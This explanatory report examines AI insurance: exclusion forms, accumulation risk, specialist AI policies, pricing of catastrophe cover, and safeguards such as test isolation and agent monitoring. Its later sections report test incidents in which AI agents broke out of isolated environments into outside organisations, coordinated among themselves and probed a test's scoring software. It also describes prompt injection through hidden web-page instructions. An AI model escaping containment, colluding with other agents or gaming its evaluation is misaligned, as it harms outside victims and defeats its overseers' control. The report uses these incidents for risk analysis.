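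A policy that is silent on AI can help a policyholder with a claim, since older policies are often broad and have no AI exclusion, as Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out. But silent cover gives the shop no reason to test its chatbot. The insurer doesn't know the chatbot exists, so it charges the same whether or not the shop tests it, much as the Illinois fund charged the same for old and new fuel tanks.

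### The new exclusions

Verisk's forms unit, the Insurance Services Office, writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and similar content, and insurers could use them from January 2026. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes three of the forms:

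| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes | Example of a claim the insurer would no longer pay |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A chatbot's advice poisons a customer |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A chatbot libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | An AI-written manual leads a buyer to wire an appliance wrongly |

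Insurers have been quick to file exclusions for generative AI. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that an insurance marketplace counted 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier, and that 2,369 were in force. These figures don't show how many policies contain an exclusion, because an insurer that filed three forms in 40 states could account for 120 records without adding the exclusion to any policy.

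AIG and Chubb, for example, can use Verisk's exclusions. AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically, but it told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. In November 2026, Bloomberg Law still described use of the exclusions as limited.

Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions, such as W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI. An exclusion's reach also depends on how its wording connects the AI to the loss. Suppose a van hits a cyclist while following a route chosen by AI software. An exclusion of claims *for* faulty AI output might not apply, but one for claims *arising out of* AI might, even if the driver was careless. Verisk is considering an exclusion for AI agents. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers may also reduce cover less visibly, by narrowing definitions in the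 main policy.

In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions in a letter to leading insurers. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, called excluding AI a "backward step" that would create uncertainty and disputes, and said Marsh would advise clients to look for other insurers if one imposed an exclusion. Marsh represents buyers, who would lose cover they now get at no extra charge. It is probably right about disputes if insurers use wording as broad as Berkley's. A narrow exclusion, offered alongside a separate AI policy, could make cover clearer and give the insurer a reason to ask about the chatbot.

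CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow AI adoption in America. The more immediate effect may be on small firms, which are less likely to have a broker who notices a new exclusion in their renewal documents.

### One model, thousands of claims

Most claims so far have been separate disputes. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It found that most incidents involved misinformation and that lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, cites a count of more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. In one of the larger cases, the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking at least $110m from Google because its AI search summaries allegedly made the false statement that a state attorney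 general was suing Wolf River.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could handle a single $400m loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. If a faulty update to a widely used model cost 10,000 firms $1m each, insurers could owe $10bn within weeks. Each claim would be small, so limits on individual policies would do little to reduce the total.

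Businesses all over the world use models from a few developers, so spreading cover across countries and industries protects an insurer less from AI losses than from floods and earthquakes. An insurer could instead limit how many of its customers depend on one model, but with silent cover it often doesn't know which models they use.

The losses can also fall under several types of policy. Romanosky and Robinson identify five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across policy types. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026), an article on work by Verisk, describes a security incident in a popular office AI tool as a sign that cyber and professional liability claims could arise together. An insurer selling both might wrongly think it had spread its risk, when a single failure could lead to claims under both.

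Leung and colleagues, who compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, regard dependence on a few models as the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. Their list of the hardest threats to insure also includes AI agents that can read private data, receive untrusted text and send messages out. An attacker can steal data through such an agent by hiding instructions in a web page. A company can fix this by redesigning its agent, but the risk remains that the model's developer will make a mistake affecting everyone who uses it.

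### What businesses can buy

A small market now sells cover that explicitly includes AI:

| Seller | Main purpose of the cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50m |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Small firms' liability for injuries, property damage and advertising claims involving AI |
| Armilla | False output from AI models, and wider AI liability |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents |
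| Testudo | Liability claims over generative AI |
| Coalition | Fraud using faked voices or video, and help in responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| QBE | Fines under the EU's AI Act, for firms that show they meet its governance rules |

Munich Re has insured model performance since 2018. Its main concern is drift, where the data a model processes in use become less like its training data and its results get worse. Suppose a software company promises a bank that its model will miss no more than 2% of fraudulent payments, and the model begins to miss 5%. The company owes the bank compensation, and a policy on that promise reimburses the company. The insurer and the software company can agree in advance how to measure the share of fraudulent payments missed, so the loss is definite and nobody has to prove negligence. An ordinary liability policy, by contrast, pays only after someone makes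 a claim against the policyholder.

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo all have links to Lloyd's. Specialist firms like these typically design the policy and assess the customer, while established insurers supply most of the money for claims. This arrangement gives a young company access to far more capital than it could raise alone. It may also weaken the specialist's incentive to refuse a bad risk, because the specialist earns a commission on each sale while the insurers pay most of the loss. Insurers can reduce this problem by tying part of the commission to later claims.

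Before offering cover, insurers often run simulations to see how often an AI system makes errors. Underwriters also ask for records of bias tests, evaluation results, model documentation, and rules for when a person must review the system's output, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*. If the policy incorporates the company's answers, they can become warranties, and the company can lose its cover if an answer is false.

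David Halbreich, a lawyer for policyholders interviewed in that article, advises companies to resist this. He suggests that a false statement should count only if it was important and somebody knew it was false. He also notes that it is easier for a risk manager to confirm that the company has a rule than to confirm that staff follow it. His advice is sensible for a buyer, but it leaves the insurer with the same weakness that the cyber questionnaires had.

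Conditions can also discourage people from reporting problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That might make directors act on such reports, but it might also make them prefer that staff not put problems in writing.

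Even a policy sold as AI insurance may exclude the AI its customer uses. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, Bloomberg Law reports. If a supplier replaces the model during the year, the new one may not be covered. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read literally, that exclusion could apply to almost any large language model, since even its developers can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer.

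Many professional liability policies cover claims made during the policy year, but only for mistakes made after a specified date. Suppose a model starts giving bad answers in March 2025, a customer notices in September 2026, and the policy covers mistakes made from January 2026. The insurer may refuse at least part of the claim. Halbreich advises buyers to negotiate the earliest date they can.

Leung and colleagues base their comparison on insurers' public statements, and warn that the comparison probably overstates how much AI cover the policies contain. Even if an insurer's advertisement mentions false output, the insurer may not pay for a particular false statement.

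### What frontier developers have

Most of these products are designed for businesses that use AI or sell fairly narrow applications of it. A frontier developer, which trains the most capable general-purpose models, may face claims from all of those businesses at once, and from people its models harm directly.

Frontier developers have ordinary corporate insurance, including general liability and cyber policies. OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5bn copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

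OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that it would own, according to a Greek account of the same report, Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for cyber and social media liabilities. If OpenAI put $2bn into a captive and then lost a $2bn lawsuit, it would pay with its own money, just as it would without a captive. A captive can set money aside for victims and give the company access to reinsurers, but nobody outside the company examines its safety unless a reinsurer demands checks.

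When Anthropic filed for a share offering on 26 October 2026, it warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The National Law Review reports that Anthropic also said it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The warning is useful evidence because Anthropic has the money to buy a great deal of insurance and presumably knows what brokers have offered it. It is not a forecast, though, since companies selling shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

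OpenAI gave prospective investors its own list of risks in early 2026. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* describes warnings about Microsoft, computing power, chip supplies and lawsuits. It describes no similar statement about insurance, though a news summary could easily have left one out.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers are, however, competing to insure AI data centres, which Aon calls the industry's biggest opportunity ever. A data centre has a known rebuilding cost and a fire in one doesn't spread to others, whereas nobody can set an upper limit on the losses that a model used by millions of people might cause.

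Developers may also be easier to sue than earlier internet companies. Section 230, a 1996 American law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks it may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content.

Insurers sell some specialist policies to the large developers, partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has assessed the risk. A small policy should give them less reassurance, because an insurer that would pay at most $50m has little reason to study accidents that would cost far more.

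In its study, AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100bn of direct damage, and trillions more in wider losses if insurers withdrew cover and investors and customers lost confidence in AI. AIUC has an interest in a large figure, and the estimate depends heavily on the accident imagined. But even if $100bn were ten times too high, covering the direct damage would take 200 policies with Munich Re's $50m limit. Covering the full $100bn would take 2,000. The American nuclear scheme has about 54 times as much money available as OpenAI's reported cover.

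Anthropic could pay far more itself. It had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it has promised to spend around $450bn on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If an accident bankrupted the company, victims might have to compete with its cloud suppliers for whatever was left.

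Limits this low would give a developer little financial reason to be careful, as with the chemical firm's $5bn policy. Suppose a developer has $300m of cover and a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that exhausts it. A precaution that halved that chance would lower the insurer's expected claims by $1.5m a year. Anthropic took in that much about every 12 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8bn.

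## Can the catastrophic risks of advanced AI be priced?

Frontier developers have little catastrophe cover partly because insurers don't know what to charge for it. How hard the cover is to price depends on the size of the loss.

### Three sizes of loss

Insurers can price frequent AI losses much as they price car accidents. A self-driving car that hits a parked van leaves a repair bill and a police report, and thousands of such crashes give an insurer a claims record. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can model most AI risks, but they accept that insurers could model these crashes fairly reliably. Chatbots' false statements are harder to count, but they happen often enough for an insurer to correct a bad price within a year or two.

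Large catastrophes that somebody could still pay for are harder to price. Suppose an AI agent attacks a regional power company, and hundreds of factories and shops lose a week's business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (AIUC, 2026) estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. Trout puts the ceiling at about $20bn, because even companies that combine several very large policies don't get more cover than that.

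Nobody could pay for the worst losses, such as a long collapse of the national grid or an engineered pandemic. American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1tn of spare capital, according to Trout, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated 15 times as much. An insurer could charge a premium for a loss of that size but could not pay the claim.

Whether a harm can be insured depends on its type as well as its size. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts harms by how complex they are and how quickly somebody must respond. Private insurance suits simple harms with identifiable victims and a measurable cost. It works poorly for slow, diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, even if the total is well below $20bn.

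### A catastrophe model for an AI attack

To price cover for the attack on the power company, an insurer would need the same four modules as a flood model.

For the hazard module, insurers need to estimate the yearly probability of the attack. No loss record exists for such an attack, so they have to use the substitutes described below.

The exposure module needs a list of the businesses that would suffer losses. Insurers know where their customers' factories are, but they know much less about which tasks each customer has delegated to AI agents. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, points out that AI can also cause losses while working as designed, without any attacker. A list drawn up for cyberattacks would therefore miss some exposed customers.

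Past cyberattacks and software failures provide some evidence for the vulnerability module. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between $400m and $1.5bn in 2024, according to Trout. Modellers rely on invented scenarios for anything much larger. The estimates Trout collected for the United States range from $23.8bn of insured losses to $1.1tn of economic losses over five years. He thinks the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten after adjusting for what each counts.

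Insurers write the financial terms themselves, so they should know these best. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. But courts may read an exclusion narrowly. Merck's insurers argued that the NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war because Western governments had blamed the Russian military for it, but New Jersey's courts ruled for Merck. A liability insurer also has to guess whether a court would make the developer pay.

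Uncertainty in the four modules multiplies. The figures below are invented, but a range of this width would not be surprising:

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: yearly chance of the attack | 0.2% | 2% |
| Exposure: businesses affected | 100 | 1,000 |
| Vulnerability: average loss per business | $1m | $5m |
| Financial terms: share of the loss that the developer owes | 20% | 80% |
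| **Developer's total liability** | $20m | $4bn |
| **Insurer pays, with a $300m limit** | $20m | $300m |
| **Expected claims per year** | $40,000 | $6m |

The high estimate of yearly claims is 150 times the low one. Without the limit, it would be 2,000 times the low one. The limit makes the policy easier to price because the insurer doesn't need to know whether the attack would cost $300m or $4bn. It also means that the premium doesn't reflect any damage above $300m.

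### Fifteen developer-years

Suppose five developers have each run frontier models for three years without causing a catastrophe, a total of 15 developer-years. By the formula used earlier for floods, we could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one developer is below about 18%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for the five developers.

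Even the 18% upper bound holds only if the developers' accidents are independent and the risk stays constant. If their models share weaknesses and would all fail together, the record counts as only three years of evidence and the bound rises to 63%. If only the past year's systems resemble the current ones, five developer-years remain and the bound is 45%. A developer may release several models in a year, each able to do things the previous one could not.

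### Incident reports and near misses

An insurer without a record of catastrophes can count smaller accidents instead. CSIS recommends that the US government build an AI incident database at NIST, the federal standards agency, modeled on aviation's safety reporting system. It calls this the cheapest of its four proposals and says the other three depend on it, because all pricing requires data on how often losses happen and how much they cost.

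Insurers can't work out the rate of incidents from a count alone. If reports double in a year when companies run five times as many agents as the year before, the number of reported incidents per agent has fallen by 60%. NASA's aviation reporting system doesn't provide a rate either. Pilots and controllers report to it voluntarily, and NASA warns that the reports don't show how common an event is. A database for insurers would need compulsory reporting and a measure of how much companies use AI.

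It would still miss some losses. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. They also think compulsory reporting of cyberattacks could have started 20 years earlier if regulators had not expected insurers to collect the data. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act both require developers to report some incidents.

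The most serious near misses so far happened during developers' own tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

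That makes at least five incidents in a year. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an insurer must multiply the number of incidents by the share that would become catastrophes. At five incidents a year, the industry can expect a catastrophe about once in 20 years if that share is 1 in 100, but only once in 2,000 years if it is 1 in 10,000. The incidents provide little evidence about which share is closer to the truth.

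Nuclear engineers estimate how likely a reactor near miss was to become an accident by listing the safety systems that were still working and looking up how often their pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for whatever would stop a break-in by AI agents from becoming a catastrophe.

The count of five may also be too low, because developers may have missed some break-ins or not disclosed them. It may be too high as a guide to released models, because the incidents happened in tests, where a developer may have weakened the safeguards it applies to those models. The incidents are more useful as evidence of what can go wrong than as a measure of how often it will. Trout finds that insurers handle a risk much better once they have recognised it, and an underwriter must now include an escape from a developer's test in its list of scenarios.

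### Evaluations and risk models

A capability evaluation measures how often a model succeeds at a set of tasks. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. If a model solves 80% of them, an insurer still doesn't know how many people will use it to attack real companies, how good those companies' defences are or how much damage a successful attack would do.

Evaluations also go out of date. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites a RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to their plans. RAND published the result in early 2024, so it is no longer useful evidence about the best models. *Dark Speculation* adds that evaluators find only the dangers they think to test for, and that a model may conceal what it can do.

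Quantitative risk models try to get from test scores to a yearly loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes each scenario with three numbers, whose product is the expected yearly loss:

*f* · *p* · *h*

Here *f* is how many times a year somebody starts the sequence of events, *p* is the chance that it runs to the end, and *h* is the harm if it does. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It breaks each attack into standard steps. Experts, and language models simulating experts, then estimate how a model with a given score on Cybench or a similar test would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their success rate and the harm. A computer draws many random values from the estimated ranges and multiplies them to get a range for the total.

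Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year at an attack that succeeds once in 2,000 tries and does $2bn of harm. The expected loss is $200m a year. If the experts could be wrong about each number by a factor of three in either direction, and their errors are independent, the simulation gives a range of about $30m to $1.3bn. If all three errors push the estimate in the same direction, the range is $7m to $5.4bn. Simulated experts may be more prone to such shared errors, because language models are trained on much the same text.

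*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows another weakness of these models. It divides AI-assisted harm into ten types, but the figures for each type were set to add up to a total fixed in advance, so the breakdown is not independent evidence for that total. The model also assumes that AI gives defenders no help, so it estimates harm before any improvement in defence. The paper acknowledges both limits and recommends replacing its assumptions with data, including cyber insurance claims. An insurer that priced policies from the model today would be relying on assumptions that insurers' own claims data are meant to help replace.

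*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests reviewing such a model if it implies a tenfold rise in damage but yearly estimates of real harm show no rise. This check works for common fraud, but not for an attack that the model predicts once a century. For rare attacks, the models are mainly useful for showing exactly where experts disagree.

### Forecasts and scenarios

Expert forecasts at least give a probability directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe before 2100, killing at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 2.1%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are chances of about 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,600 a year. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly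 converged.

Neither figure is much use for setting a premium. The forecasts concern a disaster that no insurer could pay for, and they predate all current models. Few forecasters expect the risk to be the same every year, so the yearly averages may be far too high for some years and too low for others. Answers also depend on how the question describes the outcome. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% with one wording and 10% with another.

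Insurers would do better to ask forecasters how likely a named developer is to owe more than $300m for a catastrophe next year. Forecasters could also answer this question for losses of $1m and $10m, which happen more often, so insurers could see within a few years whose estimates were good. That record would be weaker evidence of the forecasters' skill with larger losses than with smaller ones.

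Insurers can also estimate what a catastrophe would cost before anyone knows how likely it is. The US Treasury already makes them do this for terrorism. One exercise described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind and the area of contamination. Insurers had to estimate their property, business interruption and workers' compensation losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a similar government exercise for AI.

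The terrorism exercise estimates the size of a loss but not its probability, so a version for AI would help insurers assess exposure and vulnerability but not hazard. It could still be very useful, because an insurer that worked through a failure of one widely used model would learn how many of its policies might have to pay out.

Carpenter and colleagues want to add the probabilities. An agency would write a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its cost and how often to expect it. The agency would publish the results and write another scenario. If *λ* is the expected number of such events a year and *ξ* the average loss from one, the expected yearly loss from all the scenarios is

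*λ*₁*ξ*₁ + *λ*₂*ξ*₂ + *λ*₃*ξ*₃ + …

An analyst who counts only events that have already happened leaves out other possible events and so underestimates the total risk. Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can give a lurid scenario a very low probability. In their mathematical model, this separation corrects exaggerated fears if the underwriters' errors about frequency shrink quickly enough as the imagined disaster gets larger. This assumption is doubtful, since underwriters have no more experience of enormous AI disasters than anyone else. The procedure can add dangers to insurers' list, but the probabilities assigned to them would still be judgments.

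### What insurers would charge

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout reports that a few large ones might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of roughly 6–10% of the limit. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500m. These figures are not quotes, and no insurer has risked money on them. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit, and nuclear operators paid about 0.24% in 1981.

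The simplest way to get a probability from the price is to multiply the price by the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. Trout gives 40–60% as the usual target. At 50%, a price of 6–10% of the limit implies a 3–5% chance each year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. Five developers with that risk would have one such loss between them every four to seven years on average.

This calculation assumes that every claim uses the whole limit. If smaller claims are also likely, the chance of a full loss is lower. It also assumes that an insurer spends as much of its premium on claims for a rare catastrophe as for ordinary business, although capital usually takes a much larger share of a catastrophe premium. The implied chance changes a great deal with the method:

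| How the insurer sets its price | Implied chance at 6% of the limit | Implied chance at 10% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half the premium pays claims | 3% | 5% |
| A fifth pays expenses, and investors want 8% on capital equal to a quarter of the limit | 2.8% | 6% |
| The same, plus a 54% loading for ambiguity | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| A fifth pays expenses, and investors want 8% on capital equal to the whole limit | Below zero | 0% |

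In the last row, the insurer cannot count on its other business to help cover the loss, so it sets aside the full limit. Even a 10% premium then covers expenses and capital but leaves nothing for claims. The prices Trout reports are therefore consistent with both a 5% chance of catastrophe and a chance close to zero.

Insurers are reluctant to cover more than $500m. If they refuse to do so at any price, it is probably because they don't want to risk so much capital on a danger they can't model, rather than because they expect larger losses to be common. A $1bn loss must be rarer than a $500m one, so the second $500m of cover should cost less per dollar than the first, as the higher slices of nuclear cover did.

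The developers could afford the cover. At a premium of 10% of the limit, a $300m policy costs $30m a year, and Anthropic took in that much about every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. According to the summary of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC argues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, catastrophe models and standards. But the summary also warns that AI is becoming harder to insure, because agents are gaining abilities faster than they are becoming reliable and because many businesses depend on a few models.

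### Is a cautious price enough?

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers don't need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe. They need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, and they can set it high where evidence is limited. Insurers covered satellite launches and commercial reactors before they had a loss record for either. Policies would last a year, and a large new training run or the public release of a model's weights would lead the insurer to reassess the price.

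Weil is right that this can be enough to sell a policy. An insurer that charges 8% on a $300m limit receives $24m a year. If it spends a fifth of that on expenses, it breaks even, before the cost of capital, when the yearly chance of a full loss is 6.4%. It therefore matters little to the insurer whether the true chance is 0.1% or 1%.

That difference matters a great deal for safety. If a developer halved a 1% chance of catastrophe, its insurer would save $1.5m a year, a sixteenth of this premium. An insurer that is unsure of the probability by a factor of ten has little basis for granting that discount. Weil expects the surcharge for uncertainty to help, since a developer could lower it by letting insurers examine its systems. This would reward openness, which isn't quite the same as safety, but it would make unsafe practices harder to hide.

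He also expects competition to keep prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses customers. For rare catastrophes, this correction could take decades. Suppose an insurer covers five developers at a price that assumes each has a 1% yearly chance of a loss, when the true chance is 3%. The insurer has a 47% chance of going five years without a claim, and in that time it can take customers from a rival that judged the risk correctly. Overcharging would also be hard to prove, because ten years without a loss at any of the five would still be consistent with a 5% yearly chance for each.

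Schwarcz and Wolff go further and argue that insurers will fail to price the risk of individual companies. They expect the problems of cyber insurance to be worse for AI, because AI systems are so hard to audit and there is even less agreement about which safeguards work. A careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

Trout accepts that this is a serious difficulty but says government agencies would face it too. He argues that, as with cyber insurance, even a crude price discourages some risky growth, but the effect would be tiny at the coverage limits now on offer. A $24m premium is about 0.04% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate. His stronger reply is that an insurer that can't price a safeguard can still refuse to cover companies that lack it, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. The insurer would have to know which safeguards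 to demand, but not how much each one reduces expected claims.

Weil concedes that no premium will reflect the most extreme risks, because such losses would bankrupt the insurer too. But he argues that the same precautions reduce both the losses an insurer could pay and those it couldn't. His example is the Hugging Face break-in, since weak safeguards and poor containment could also lead to something much worse. The argument is persuasive for containment, but less so for filters that stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, because these prevent few ordinary claims and so save an insurer little.

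Unsettled law adds to the uncertainty. A liability insurer pays only if the developer is legally liable to the victims. If the chance that a court will find the developer liable could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, expected claims can vary fourfold even when the chance of an accident is agreed. Strict liability would narrow that range because victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

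Strict liability might also make compensation more expensive. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld makes this argument in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract Robinette reproduces on a law blog. Suppose an AI product injures a woman whose health insurance already covers her $50,000 hospital bill. If the seller must compensate her as well, its liability insurer covers the same injury, and she helps pay for that second policy through higher prices. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave people worse off unless it improves safety enough to justify the extra cost. His objection is strongest for ordinary injuries. After an attack on a power company, many businesses' own policies would exclude losses from the failure of outside infrastructure, so a developer's liability insurance would duplicate much less of their coverage.

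## Can an insurer verify that an AI developer has reduced the risk?

Trout argues that an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a safeguard, even if the insurer cannot work out how much the safeguard reduces the risk. But the insurer has to find out whether the developer has the safeguard, and whether the safeguard was still working on the day of an accident.

### What a condition needs

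An insurance condition works best if the measure it requires lowers the risk, an inspector can see it, it stays in place, and the insurer can check after a loss that it was there. A backflow valve meets all four criteria. The columns of a Turkish apartment block do worse because someone can remove one after the inspection.

AI safeguards are easier to remove than columns. Suppose a developer changes its systems every week, and each week's changes have a 2% chance of disabling a safeguard without anyone noticing. If an inspector finds the safeguard working today, the chance that it still works after *n* weeks is

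0.98^*n*

That is 77% after three months and 35% after a year. A yearly inspection, however thorough, provides little information about the months just before the next one.

The policy's wording also matters, because a requirement for "reasonable security" will leave the insurer and the developer arguing after a loss about what was reasonable. A court can decide whether the developer complied with a more specific condition, such as that no test environment may have a route to the open internet.

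### Six possible conditions

| Condition | What an inspector would examine | When the finding goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Who can copy the files, and whether hired attackers can reach them | When staff, suppliers or data centres change |
| Isolation of test environments | The networks, passwords and outside services that a model can reach during a test | Whenever someone sets up or alters a test |
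| Monitoring of agents | The share of actions that the developer records, and how staff respond to alarms | With each new model or tool |
| Pre-release evaluations | The tests, the version of the model and the decision that followed | When the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools |
| Incident reporting | Internal alarms and messages, compared with the reports sent out | When the next incident happens |
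| Staged release | Who has access at each stage, and the rule for moving to the next | At the next stage |

Isolating tests from outside networks is the safeguard with the most direct evidence. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, and a closed network would probably have stopped them. But isolation is hard to verify by inspection because there are so many tests. If a developer sets up 10,000 test environments a year and 0.1% of them have a fault, ten are dangerous. An inspector who checks 100 at random has a 90% chance of missing all ten. The insurer would do better to require software that checks every environment before a test can start, and to inspect that software.

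An insurer could require a developer to protect its model weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Companies have long experience of protecting valuable files, so an inspector would know what to look for. But copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice a theft. If criminals used the stolen model a year later, their victims might not be able to trace it to the theft, in which case the developer's insurer would pay nothing. The insurer therefore gains less from this requirement than the public does.

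An inspector can measure how well a developer monitors its agents by planting 100 forbidden actions among their ordinary work and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90, its true catch rate for actions of that kind is probably between 83% and 95%. The result is weaker evidence about kinds of action that the inspector didn't plant. Catching an action reduces the loss only if a person or software stops the agent in time.

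Another advantage of monitoring is that it leaves records. METR could count the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before the Hugging Face break-in only because a record of them survived. An insurer needs the same kind of evidence to show whether a developer kept to its policy.

An evaluation makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the result. A useful insurance condition would therefore specify what the developer must do after a given result. For example, if a model can complete a certain kind of cyberattack without help, the developer might have to limit access to the model until outsiders have tested its safeguards.

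Incident reporting also works indirectly, by helping developers avoid the next accident. California already requires some reports, but Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's threshold for reporting as high. In September 2026 the governor asked for ways to extend the law to losses of control such as that year's break-ins. An insurer could set a lower threshold in its policy. The insurer should penalise a developer for hiding an incident, not for having one, or staff will have a reason to keep quiet.

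An insurer can easily observe a staged release, which limits the damage from common faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. If 10,000 people make ten requests a day each, the fault should appear after about ten days. With 100 million users, it would appear 1,000 times on the first day. Staged release helps less against rare misuse, because the trusted customers who get a model first are unlikely to misuse it. It would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, since they happened during tests.

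Nobody has measured how much any of these conditions lowers insurers' claims. A developer could help by giving a new monitor to a random half of its agent projects and comparing the number of incidents in each half. For now, the case for most of the conditions is based on engineering judgment and a few accidents.

### How outsiders check AI companies now

AIUC, Trout's employer, has written a standard, AIUC-1, for companies that sell AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor checks the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, obey instructions hidden in a document, invent facts or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, but the company has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months. In the example above, testing every three months instead of once a year would raise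 the chance that a safeguard still works just before the next check from 35% to 77%.

Companies want such certificates partly because customers ask for reassurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give the example of Microsoft, which promised in late 2023 to protect customers of its Copilot tools from copyright claims. OpenAI, Adobe and others soon made similar promises. A small company can offer comparable reassurance by buying insurance, but only if it adopts the safeguards the insurer requires.

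All three writers work for AIUC or advise it, and the company benefits when customers value its standard. Certified agents are also too new for insurance claims to show whether they are safer. A frontier developer faces weaker pressure from customers over catastrophic risks than over other risks, because many victims of a catastrophe would not be its customers.

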